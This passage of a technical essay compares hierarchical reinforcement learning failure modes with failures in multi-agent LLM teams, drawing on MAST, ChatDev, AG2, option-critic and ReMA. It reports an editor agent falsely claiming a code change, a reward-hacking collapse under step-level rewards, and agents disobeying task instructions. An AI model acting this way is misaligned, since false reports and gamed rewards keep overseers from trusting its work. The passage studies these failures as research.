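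A prompted orchestrator's only information about its subagents comes from its prompt and the run so far. However, overestimation contributes less to the failure here than in HRL. HAC's manager searches for the subgoal with the highest estimated value, which favours subgoals it has overestimated, whereas a prompted orchestrator usually compares only a few ways of dividing the work. Orchestrators trained with reinforcement learning may be more prone to this failure, unless their training includes plenty of subtasks that subagents fail.

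*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) provides some evidence from a system halfway between the two fields. Its manager and worker are small trained networks that play TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which the player makes a target item from intermediate ones. The manager gives the worker subgoals as text, such as a request for six birch planks. During the manager's training, a subgoal that the worker cannot reach leaves the game state unchanged, so a plan that depends on it earns no reward.

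The trained manager and worker made the target item in 58 percent of games when they used subgoals of a type designed by hand. When the worker instead followed a fixed list of subgoals taken from successful games, it made the item in 24 percent. Every subgoal on the list was achievable in principle, but this worker could not always achieve it. Lu and colleagues found that the trained manager learned to propose easier subgoals. The manager could also propose a new subgoal after a failure, which a fixed list does not allow, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from choosing better subgoals and how much came from being able to try another one.

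Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task needs six subgoals in a row and the worker reaches each one 90 percent of the time, the task succeeds about 53 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it succeeds about 74 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern, with overall success rising faster the more reliable the worker already was.

### Subgoals that are met at the expense of the whole

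A worker can also reach its subgoal perfectly and still make the overall result worse. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates this with a robot that has to leave one room by either of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. MAXQ is a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the system learns a policy for each. Here one subtask is to leave the first room and the other is to get to the goal. Suppose the distances are as follows:

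| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Each step gives a reward of −1, and the first subtask ends at either door. The worker gets −3 for reaching the near door and −5 for reaching the far door, so it takes the near door. The whole route then takes 13 steps, when 9 were possible. More training will not help, because the worker has already found the best solution to the subtask it was given.

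Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it, and hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy gets more total reward. The 13-step route is recursively optimal, and the nine-step route is hierarchically optimal. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible, because the hierarchy can rule out good behavior. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

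An extra reward at the end of the subtask, which Dietterich calls a pseudo-reward, can correct the worker's choice between the two doors. If it equals the value of what remains, −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one, the totals are −13 and −9, and the worker chooses the far door. Any pseudo-reward that favors the far door by more than 2 has the same effect. But to set it, the system needs the value of the rest of the task, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses and solves it again. This can take as long as solving the undivided problem. In Dietterich's own experiments, the programmer marked some endings as good and gave the others a large penalty.

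Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it makes subtasks reusable. A worker that ignores what comes next can leave the room the same way whatever the larger task is. Where the destination matters, the designer can make it an input to the subtask, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains. The worker can then choose the door that makes the whole journey shortest, but it has to learn a policy that covers more situations.

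Reaching a subgoal too soon can also do harm. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, consider a robot that has to return a tennis ball. A worker that is rewarded more for reaching each racket position sooner may have the racket in place before the ball arrives. Their manager therefore specifies both the subgoal and when the worker should reach it. With this addition, their system solved three new tasks with moving elements on which earlier methods failed to learn a stable solution.

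The same fault can easily occur in an agent team. Suppose an orchestrator asks for a short summary of a contract, and the subagent writes a good one that leaves out the clause the next subagent needs. The subagent followed the instruction, but the instruction did not say to include that clause. This fully parallels the two-door problem, since in both cases the lower level meets a standard that omits something the larger task depends on.

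Such a case would probably have a different label in MAST. In the ChatDev runs where the framework had inserted a setting for a graphical interface, the programmer agent followed that setting instead of the user's instructions.

The remedy also looks similar in the two fields. An HRL designer can add the destination to the worker's inputs, and a planner can tell a subagent what its result is for. The planner in HyperAgent, one of the systems in MAST, sends each subagent a request with a field for background and rationale, but nobody seems to have measured how much that field helps. A language model has an advantage because it can often act on a stated purpose immediately, while an HRL worker has to learn what to do for each destination.

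### Four MAST modes that concern the instruction

Four of MAST's failure modes are about how agents treat their instructions: disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, failing to ask for clarification, and task derailment. Together they account for 27.5 percent of all labels. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* also reports how often each mode occurred when two software-company frameworks used open models, and the table gives these counts out of 100 runs.

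| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 35 | 76 | 12 | 94 |
| Disobey role specification | 4 | 45 | 1 | 12 |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 1 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| Task derailment | 9 | 76 | 0 | 57 |

The choice of model made a very large difference within the same framework. With MetaGPT, for example, the number of runs in which agents disobeyed the task rose from 12 to 94 when the model changed. CodeLlama's figures are a poor guide to current teams, but they show that these failures depend partly on how well the model follows instructions.

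Some runs succeeded even though agents disobeyed the task. In the smaller set of GPT-4o runs, the reported rates of disobedience work out to six of 22 successful runs and eight of 38 failed ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the label often covers departures that did not stop the program from working.

Disobeying a role has no counterpart in HRL, because an HRL worker's role limits which actions it can take. In Dietterich's taxi example, the navigation subtask can only move the taxi north, south, east or west, so it cannot pick up a passenger. A language-model agent's role is usually just a description in its prompt. In ChatDev, either of the two agents in a conversation can end it by writing a special marker, and the chief product officer sometimes did so before the chief executive had agreed. An HRL-style fix would make the software ignore that marker when the product officer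 writes it.

Task derailment partly resembles a failure in HRL, where small errors can lead a worker into situations it has not learned to handle, and it then makes more errors. Lu and colleagues found that their worker failed most often when earlier mistakes had left it with an unusual set of items. *Multi²* describes errors accumulating similarly in language-model agents, and adds that roles set only by prompts can become less distinct as the context grows.

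But some derailment has nothing to do with accumulated errors. In one AG2 run, the question was how much a man had spent at a market. The agents correctly worked out $4,500, then calculated how much money he had left and submitted that amount, $5,500. The conversation had been short and uneventful, yet the agents replaced the question with a different one. An HRL worker receives its subgoal as an input at every step until the manager changes it, so the worker can't swap it for another.

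### Agents that do not ask

An HRL worker has no action for asking its manager a question. It has little need to ask what a subgoal means, because the subgoal is exact, but it could benefit from asking the reason for it. The robot at the two doors would have chosen correctly if it had been given its next destination. When the inability to ask causes a failure in HRL, the failure is a badly chosen route rather than a misunderstanding.

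Agents in a team can usually ask for clarification, and some are instructed to. AppWorld's service agents, for example, are supposed to ask their supervisor whenever something is unclear. In one run, the task was to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent correctly asked for an access token, but the supervisor looked up the account passwords, and the system then used the password as the token. Being able to ask and having a general instruction to do so didn't lead to a check on whether a password would work, because an agent has to notice that it is unsure before it can ask.

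Asking another agent may not help either. ChatDev encourages its agents to request further details before they answer, but the agent they ask often knows nothing about the user's wishes beyond the original request, and only the user can supply what that request left out.

### The Wordle program and ChatDev's roles

Cemri and colleagues argue that such failures come from the design of the team, using a word game as an example. A user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When told explicitly to pick a random new word each day and not to use a fixed word bank, ChatDev still produced a program with a fixed list, along with new errors.

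The first program may not have been a failure. The original Wordle also took its answers from a prepared list, and the request did not rule one out. The second program did break a stated requirement, and the wording was clear, so ambiguity does not explain the failure well. The requirement may have been lost between ChatDev's phases, or the agents may not have seen how to meet it. A game without a word list has to get its words from somewhere else, such as an online dictionary, and agents without access to such a service may have built the nearest thing they could. In that case the second program would be an example of an unreachable subgoal, although it is labeled as a case of an agent disobeying.

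The trace could help distinguish these explanations. If the programmer agent never received the requirement, the error was in the handover. If it received the requirement and discussed the difficulty, the subgoal was probably out of reach, and the right response would have been to tell the user. If it received the requirement but wrote the list without comment, the model most likely failed to follow the instruction.

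Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev by rewriting its role prompts. With the same model and user requests, success on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from eight tasks (25.0 percent) to 11 (34.4 percent). This gain of 9.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of such a difference is about 11 points if the runs are independent. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the new prompts raised the score only from 89.6 to 90.3 percent.

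It is also unclear what caused the gain, if it was real. The new prompts gave the chief executive the authority to end conversations, but they also told the tester to check edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. The paper attributes the 9.4 points to clearer roles in one place and to the chief executive's final say in another, but better testing could explain them just as well. A separate change to the workflow, which let the process finish only after the chief technology officer confirmed that all reviews were satisfied, brought the result to 40.6 percent, or 13 tasks. This fits the idea that a rule in the software is more effective than an instruction in a prompt, although two extra tasks are very weak evidence.

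### When an HRL worker receives text

If misreading depends on language, it should appear in HRL when the manager gives subgoals in words. *SCOPE* allows a partial test. Its worker receives text, so it could mistake "birch" for "oak". But a short program checks the player's inventory to decide whether the worker has met each subgoal, which gives every subgoal an exact meaning. A worker that fetched oak instead of birch would fail the check and receive no reward, so training would tend to correct the mistake. Any remaining misreading would appear as a missed subgoal.

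Lu and colleagues examined what happens when subgoals are vague or wrong. Leaving out the quantities made the results somewhat worse, but swapping item names did far more damage. With a quarter of the names swapped, the pair completed only 9 percent of games, compared with 56 percent for the normal system. This was also much worse than having no subgoals at all, since an agent without them completed 28 percent. With all the names swapped, the pair completed 2 percent. The study did not test misreading directly, but a worker that confused one item with another would go after the same wrong things.

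Textual subgoals therefore produce the misreadings found in agent teams only when there is no exact way to tell what the text requires. *SCOPE* avoids the problem because its subgoals are only lists of items and quantities. An HRL system that used free-form instructions and had another language model judge the results could reward a worker for a misreading that the judge shared. HRL would then have a similar failure, but only because it used the same loosely defined kind of instruction.

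For agent teams, this suggests treating subtasks differently depending on whether they have an exact test. If the orchestrator can attach one, such as a set of inputs and the outputs a function must return, it can treat a misreading like any other missed subgoal and choose an easier subtask or try again. A request like "make the report more persuasive" has no such test, so the easiest way to find out what the orchestrator meant may be for the subagent to ask before it starts.

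## Subtasks that stop too early, too late or never

A clear, reachable and useful subtask can still fail because it ends at the wrong time. HRL systems often learn when to end an option, and researchers know quite precisely how that learning goes wrong. Agent teams seldom learn when to stop, and instead rely on a sentence in a prompt, a step limit, or an agent's message that the work is done. Three MAST failure modes relate to stopping (step repetition, unawareness of termination conditions, and premature termination), and together they received 34.3 percent of all labels.

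### How option-critic learns to end an option

Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced option-critic in 2017. It learns the options' policies, their termination functions and the manager's policy at the same time, using only the reward for the task. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) explains how option-critic adjusts the termination functions and proposes a fix for the fault this causes.

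Suppose an option o has just brought the agent to the state s′, where the option ends with probability β. Let Q(s′, o) be the expected return if it continues and V(s′) the expected return if the manager chooses afresh. Arriving in s′ is then worth

U = (1 − β)·Q(s′, o) + β·V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β·A(s′, o)

where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the option's advantage, the amount by which continuing beats choosing again. A small increase in β changes U by −A times that increase. If the advantage is positive, β should fall and the option should last longer. If it is negative, β should rise. Averaging over the states that the agent visits gives the termination gradient, which indicates how to change the termination function's parameters ϑ to raise the expected return J:

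∂J/∂ϑ = −γ · E[A(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ]

The rule becomes one-sided when the manager always picks the best option, because V(s′) is then the highest Q-value of any option. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) points out that the best option then has an advantage of exactly zero. Every worse option has a negative advantage, so the update can make an option stop sooner but never make it last longer.

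If four options are worth 10, 9, 9 and 9 in some state, their advantages are 0, −1, −1 and −1. The update therefore doesn't change the first option's chance of ending, but makes the other three more likely to end. In practice the manager usually explores a little. If it picks at random 10 percent of the time, V falls to 9.925 and the best option gets a small positive advantage of 0.075. The update still pushes each of the others toward ending about 12 times as strongly as it pushes the best option toward continuing.

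The best option probably shrinks too because which option is best changes from state to state and the estimates of Q are noisy. Whenever the current option appears slightly worse than another, its β goes up, and almost nothing brings it down again. The agent loses no reward by stopping, because the manager can pick the same option again at the next step. But the manager ends up making a decision at every step, which removes the benefit of having options. This form of option degeneration is the opposite of one option taking over the whole task.

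### A charge for every ending

Harb and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty η, the deliberation cost, from the reward each time an option ends, even if the manager then picks the same option again. In the termination gradient, A becomes A + η, so η acts as a margin. With η = 0.5 in the example above, an option that is 1 behind the best still ends, but one that is only 0.3 behind continues, and the gradient now clearly favors continuing the best option.

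A long option spreads the charge over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability q in every state, its expected duration, with later steps discounted in the same way as later rewards, is

d = 1 / (1 − γq)

With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.9, this comes to 1/0.109, or about 9.2 steps, and the average penalty per step is about 11 percent of η. An option that always ends after one step has q = 0 and incurs the full η at every step.

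Harb and colleagues tested the charge on four Atari games. Without it, the probability of ending an option soon rose to 100 percent, so every option lasted a single step. The charge made options last longer, and in Amidar, where the player moves along the lines of a grid, they ended mostly at intersections, where the player must choose which way to go. The table gives the final scores from the simpler version of the method, in which the decision to end an option depends on the immediate charge but not on future charges.

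| Charge (η) | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A penalty of 0.02 did best on all four games. The gain on Hero is very large, but the paper gives only one score per setting and no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even with this penalty, the hierarchy was not clearly worthwhile. A3C, the method without options on which the system was built, has higher published scores on three of the four games, although those scores come from different starting positions.

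The right charge is hard to find. Its effect depends on how large it is relative to the values of the options, so a game with large rewards needs a larger charge. When the system also counted future charges, the results were more erratic. The smallest charge gave a score of zero on Hero, while a charge of 0.025 gave 8,700 on Asterix, the best result of all.

### Replacing the fixed charge

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, removed the need to choose the size of the penalty for dropping an option. Their penalty is 1/(1 + n), where n is meant to grow the longer the agent keeps the option. It falls from 1 when n is zero to a tenth when n is nine, so it is large for an option the agent has only just begun and very small for an old one. They report higher rewards than with the original option-critic, including on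 the simulated ant.

But an option's age is a poor guide to whether it is still useful. Ammoura and colleagues base the charge on what the agent would lose by switching. If the current option is worth more than the best alternative, the charge is the difference; otherwise it is zero. This repairs the one-sided update directly, since the agent now has a reason to continue only the best option. With the values in the earlier example, the charge would be 1 for the best option and 0 for each of the others.

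Every penalty lowers the return, so a system that learned the penalty by maximizing return would set it to zero. They therefore trained a separate predictor to match the difference in value.

The first test was Four Rooms, a small grid in which an agent must find its way through doorways to a goal. All the methods reached the goal every time, so the useful comparison is the number of steps each needed. The step counts are averages over ten training runs.

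| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Endings per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.6 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Fixed charge, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| Fixed charge, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Charge that falls with time | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.6 |
| Charge from the difference in value | 19.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Long options do not show that a system has learned when to stop. The method with by far the longest options also took by far the longest routes. Its options had stopped shrinking, but they ran well past the point where switching to another would have been better. The fixed penalties also lengthened the options without shortening the routes.

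In the second test, a ball had to roll past obstacles to a goal, and the researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the new method succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a fixed penalty and 15 percent for the falling one. Under the new method, the penalty for abandoning the old options fell because those options had become less valuable. Ten episodes is a small sample, and the runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the new method still had the highest success rate, at 97 percent compared with 88 and 89 percent for the other two.

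Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) dropped the learned termination function in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*. Their manager picks each option together with its length, from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. They saw no collapse to single steps. They explain that running an option once for 16 steps earns the same reward as running it twice for eight, and that their training includes a bonus for varied choices, so training gives the manager no incentive to settle on short lengths.

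The manager learned sensible lengths for its options. In one game the agent had to collect gold and then reach a staircase before time ran out, and the manager learned to run the gold option for 16 steps, the best length. In another the agent had to fight zombies and retreat to heal. The manager chose shorter stretches for fighting than for healing, which makes sense because fighting for too long can kill the agent, while healing for too long only wastes turns. The method's weakness is that the manager has to commit to a length in advance, so if something unexpected happens at step three of a 64-step option, the option still runs to the end. In most of the experiments each option also had its own reward, which may have helped to keep the options distinct.

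*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) explains more generally why options should not last too long. When a manager plans with an imperfect model of the world, small errors compound over the length of an option. The paper derives the termination probability that best balances these errors against the deliberation cost. It also covers a setting in which the manager sees changing outside input only when an option ends. An orchestrator is in much the same position when it hears nothing from a subagent until the subagent returns. If the user's files change in the meantime, one long assignment is riskier than several short ones.

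### How agent teams decide to stop

Option-critic evaluates a termination function, trained on the return, after every step. A prompted team usually has a written rule for when a subtask ends, which may not cover what happens.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives an example from AG2 in which an assistant was working on a math problem about ribbon and gift bows that did not specify how much ribbon there was. The assistant correctly replied that the problem could not be solved. Its partner answered with a fixed message asking it to continue and to put the answer in a box. The assistant explained again that it needed more information, and the partner sent the same message again. Apparently the run could end only with a boxed answer, even when the problem had none.

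A revised prompt covered this case by telling the assistant to put "None" in the box if data were missing. On 200 school-level problems, accuracy rose from 84.8 to 89.8 percent with GPT-4 and from 84.3 to 89.0 percent with GPT-4o. But the new prompt also told the assistant to check its work, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving it another way to finish.

Another version of the system split the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. It scored 85.5 percent with GPT-4, not significantly better than the original, and 88.8 percent with GPT-4o, about the same as with the revised prompt. Letting only one agent stop the conversation therefore had no clear benefit beyond that of a better prompt.

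ChatDev's modified workflow ended only when the chief technology officer was satisfied with all the reviews, so it also needed a limit on the number of rounds. Without one, an officer who was never satisfied would have kept the team working forever. Such limits are a sensible safeguard, but a team that regularly stops at the limit has not recognized that it is finished.

Teams can also stop too early because an agent reports work that it has not done. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in Flask, a web framework, the editor reported that it had changed a function. The executor then ran a test, which failed because the change was not there. MAST labels this premature termination, since the editor ended its subtask before completing it. Without the test, an orchestrator that relied on the editor's message would have moved on.

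### Late in one framework, early in another

MAST's counts for two open models show how much the surrounding framework matters. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100 per column, in which each failure mode occurred.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
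| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

Qwen made opposite errors in the two frameworks on the same set of programming tasks. In ChatDev it almost always failed to notice that it should stop, and it almost never stopped early. In MetaGPT it rarely made that mistake, but it stopped early in nearly half the runs. This is probably because ChatDev's agents have to notice that they are done before one of them writes the closing marker, whereas a MetaGPT run can reach the last role even if the program isn't ready.

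But the model matters too. The reported rates for ChatDev with GPT-4o work out to only two missed endings in 30 runs, on a smaller set of similar tasks. A stronger model can apparently stop correctly under a rule that doesn't work for a weaker one. CodeLlama failed to recognize the end in most runs even in MetaGPT.

The table also suggests that the 34.3 percent includes some faults twice. If 96 of 100 runs show step repetition and 94 show a missed ending, at least 90 show both. A team that keeps running after it has finished has little to do except repeat steps, so one fault could easily produce both labels. In MetaGPT with Qwen, by contrast, at least 32 of the 35 runs with repetition had no missed ending, so the repetition in those runs must have had another cause.

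*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes unawareness of termination conditions as one of the more fatal failure modes, because with GPT-4o it appeared only in failed runs. Based on the paper's percentages, it appeared in four of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones. If the mode were unrelated to failure, all four cases would still be in failed runs about 15 percent of the time. The claim is plausible, since a team that cannot tell when it is finished may not understand the task, but four cases are too few to establish it.

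### Training an orchestrator to stop

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which subagent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. In a survey of 84 works up to 4 May 2026, including 42 reinforcement learning methods, Zhang found methods for training the first four decisions but none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs ended on an outside signal, such as a checker confirming the correct answer, or after a fixed number of steps. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the survey may have missed a method.

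If a checker with the correct answer ends every successful training run, the orchestrator never has to judge for itself whether it is finished, so it may not learn how. It has to make that judgment on a user's task, where there is no such checker.

Some recent systems come close to filling the gap. *E³-Orch* trains the choice between running another round and answering, which is a stopping decision whether or not the training penalizes further rounds. *Learning to Deliberate*, covered in Zhang's survey, trains agents to choose whether to persist, refine or concede. That choice is close to a stopping decision, but each agent makes it separately, and no orchestrator decides for the whole team.

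Zhang suggests adding a stop action and training it on a return that includes a penalty for each step. The orchestrator should then continue only while the expected benefit of another round exceeds its penalty. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the penalty for a round is 0.02. A round of checking that raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 83 percent is justified, but a further round that raises it only to 84 percent is not.

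Option-critic's options shrank because ending them carried no penalty. An orchestrator could have the opposite problem. Ending its run is final, and if training doesn't penalize extra rounds, it would probably run too long. The penalty should therefore apply to continuing, not to ending as the deliberation cost does. Its size would need the same care as in the Atari experiments, because too large a penalty on each round would make the orchestrator give up on hard tasks. And if the system could set the penalty itself to maximize its return, it would set it to zero, as Ammoura and colleagues showed for options.

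Ending a subtask resembles ending an option more closely than ending the whole run does. When a subagent returns early, the orchestrator can send it back, but each return requires another call to a large model. The deliberation cost is mostly an artificial penalty in the Atari agent, where choosing an option takes hardly any computation, but in an agent team it would be a real expense that the developer could measure.

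### Which stopping failures are counterparts

Unawareness of termination conditions has a full counterpart in hierarchical reinforcement learning when the rule itself is incomplete. The grasping option described earlier can run forever if the object rolls out of the robot's reach. AG2 failed on the ribbon problem for the same reason, because the person who wrote the rule had provided for success but not for failure. The remedy in both fields is to specify bad endings as well as good ones, as Dietterich's programmers and the revised AG2 prompt did.

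Hierarchical reinforcement learning has only a partial counterpart to an agent that has an adequate stopping rule but does not apply it, as when GPT-5.5 kept verifying an answer it had already recorded. An option can also run too long, as happened with the falling charge in Four Rooms, but this happens because training gave its termination function the wrong values. The software still checks that function at every step, whereas a language model may have a clear instruction to stop in its context and not act on it.

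Premature termination is a partial counterpart of options that shrink to single steps. In both cases work stops too soon, but a one-sided update trains the options to stop early, while a prompted team has had no such training. The false report in the Flask run has no equivalent in option-critic, because the manager there observes the state and does not rely on a worker's report. Early stopping could become a full counterpart if an orchestrator learned when to stop from a badly set penalty.

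Whether step repetition has a counterpart in HRL's work on termination depends on its cause. When a team repeats itself because it has not noticed that it is done, the repetition results from the missed ending and has the same counterpart. There is no counterpart when the record of the earlier step has dropped out of the context, because the stopping decision is not at fault. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the planner wrote the same opening paragraph twice, word for word, about how it would begin to investigate. The annotators also labelled the run as a conversation reset, which suggests that the planner had started over. The bug was still there, so a penalty for each further step would only have made the team give up sooner.

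## Teams that collapse into a single agent

Options can shrink to single steps, or one option can take over the whole task and leave the manager with nothing to decide. In both cases the system stops being a hierarchy. Agent teams trained with reinforcement learning can collapse in a similar way. One agent does nearly all the work, while the others copy it, sit idle or are never created.

### Why one option can take over

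Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The best action therefore depends only on the state, so a list of the best action in each state is an optimal policy. A single option that never ends can learn the whole list if its policy is flexible enough, and adding other options can't then increase the return.

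So the task's reward does not encourage the system to keep several options. One option can therefore take over, and unequal practice probably makes this likely. Suppose a manager has two options, one slightly better than the other, and picks at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks the better one. The better option gets 95 percent of the practice, so it will usually improve faster and the gap will widen. Once that option is the best in every state, option-critic's termination update no longer pushes it to end.

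A takeover doesn't always lower the final score, but it removes the reasons for having a hierarchy. According to Klissarov and colleagues, HRL agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data, partly by reusing skills from one task in another. A system with one option has reverted to ordinary reinforcement learning. It may also settle on a poor policy. In Four Rooms, the falling charge nearly produced a takeover, and the agent took roundabout routes.

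The argument also applies to agent teams, with one qualification. A capable model could often do every subtask itself, and so earn the reward for a correct answer without delegating. But a language model has a limited context and often a limited number of steps, so on a long enough task, delegation can raise the return in a way that a second option cannot.

### A reasoner that copies the planner

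The clearest evidence of one agent taking over comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, which examines an earlier training method called ReMA. ReMA trains a planner and a reasoner to solve math problems together. The planner breaks the problem down and sets intermediate goals, and the reasoner does the calculations. Both are the same model with different prompts. They take turns, and every turn in a run receives the same credit, based only on the final answer.

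After training, the reasoner often contributed almost nothing. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank message, the planner declared the work finished, and the reasoner submitted 2,520. Under the researchers' proposed improved training method, the planner asked which letters were repeated. The reasoner found both pairs and got the right answer, 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260.

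To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one message, then compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. They quantified the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small divergence means the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

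This measures whether a message changed what came next, not whether it was useful. A reasoner may have little influence when it confirms a correct calculation, and a confident mistake may have a lot. But the blank and copied replies in the traces make laziness the more likely explanation for the low influence here.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500's 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0 percent and the trained pair 74.4 percent. With prompts against laziness, which told the planner not to work out the final answer and the reasoner never to return a blank, the trained pair scored 75.6 percent. The last configuration, apparently the researchers' own method, scored 78.4 percent. The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be due to chance.

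The researchers' averages over seven math benchmarks conflict with their interpretation of the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 as a sign that laziness hurt the team.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA raised the average at every size, although a single agent trained on its own did better. A team can therefore improve while one member stops contributing, presumably because training makes the other member better at math. The team's score alone would not have shown the collapse.

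### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

The researchers trace the laziness to a detail of the training objective. ReMA samples a group of runs for each question and compares each run's reward with the group's average. The difference, after rescaling, is the run's advantage. Training makes the messages in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. To keep runs with many turns from dominating, ReMA divides each turn's contribution Z by the number of turns T in the run, so the update from one turn is

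g = Z / T

Now take a short run S and a long run L that begin identically and end with the same reward. The sizes of their updates at the same turn have the ratio

‖g_S‖ / ‖g_L‖ = (T_L / T_S) · (1/κ), where κ = ‖Z_L‖ / ‖Z_S‖

By the theorem, the short run gets the larger update whenever κ is less than T_L/T_S. If the short run has four turns, the long run has eight, and their contributions are equal, then κ is 1 and the short run gets an update twice as large. The long run would get the larger update only if its contribution were more than twice the short run's. In the first 20 steps of training, runs with a lazy reasoner had fewer turns than the others, so the researchers conclude that dividing by the number of turns favors laziness.

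The algebra is correct, but it concerns the size of an update, not its direction. The researchers say that when both runs fail, the shorter one is penalized less. Their formula implies the reverse, because dividing a negative contribution by four leaves a larger penalty than dividing it by eight. The division strengthens both the push towards short successes and the push away from short failures.

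These two effects can cancel on average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and three quarters of both the short and the long runs are correct. Before rescaling, each correct run has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong run −0.75. The advantages of three correct short runs and one wrong one add up to zero, and dividing by four still gives zero. The same is true of the long runs. If short runs are correct more often than long ones, training favors them even without the division, which only makes their updates larger relative to those of the long runs. If short runs are correct less often, the division makes training move away from them faster.

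So the division alone probably does not explain the collapse. A simpler possibility is that lazy runs were correct more often early in training. The paper cites evidence that language models do worse when they receive instructions over several turns instead of all at once. A planner that solves the problem in one message avoids that difficulty. The pair may have learned to stop cooperating because cooperation led to more mistakes at that stage.

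The new method removes the division, rewards steps that influence what follows, and trains the reasoner to discard its earlier work and restart when it has gone wrong. Putting the division back lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3 to 47.9 percent. Leaving out the reward for influence lowered it more, to 45.3 percent, and leaving out restarts lowered it to 50.6 percent. These results suggest that the division does some harm, but because they measure only accuracy, they do not show how much of the reasoner's lost influence is due to the division.

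Rewarding each turn separately did not solve the problem. When the researchers added scores from a model trained to judge individual steps of a solution, training collapsed after only 30 training steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Orchestrators that stop delegating

In ReMA, the reasoner gets a turn even if it adds nothing, but an orchestrator that creates its own subagents can stop using them. It then does everything itself, one step after another, even though it could run subagents in parallel. The Kimi team at Moonshot calls this serial collapse and describes it as a common failure in training.

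The *Kimi K2.5* technical report (2026) describes serial collapse as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the orchestrator's behavior make its results worse even though a larger change would make them better. An orchestrator that has never divided up a task will probably do it badly at first. Its early attempts earn less reward than working alone, so training discourages delegation before the orchestrator has learned to do it well. Kimi's subagents are also frozen, mainly to keep training stable, so they do not improve as the orchestrator does. Training starts with small subagents before moving to larger ones, which may reduce the reward for early delegation further.

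The report's remedy is a reward with three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures how well the system did the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

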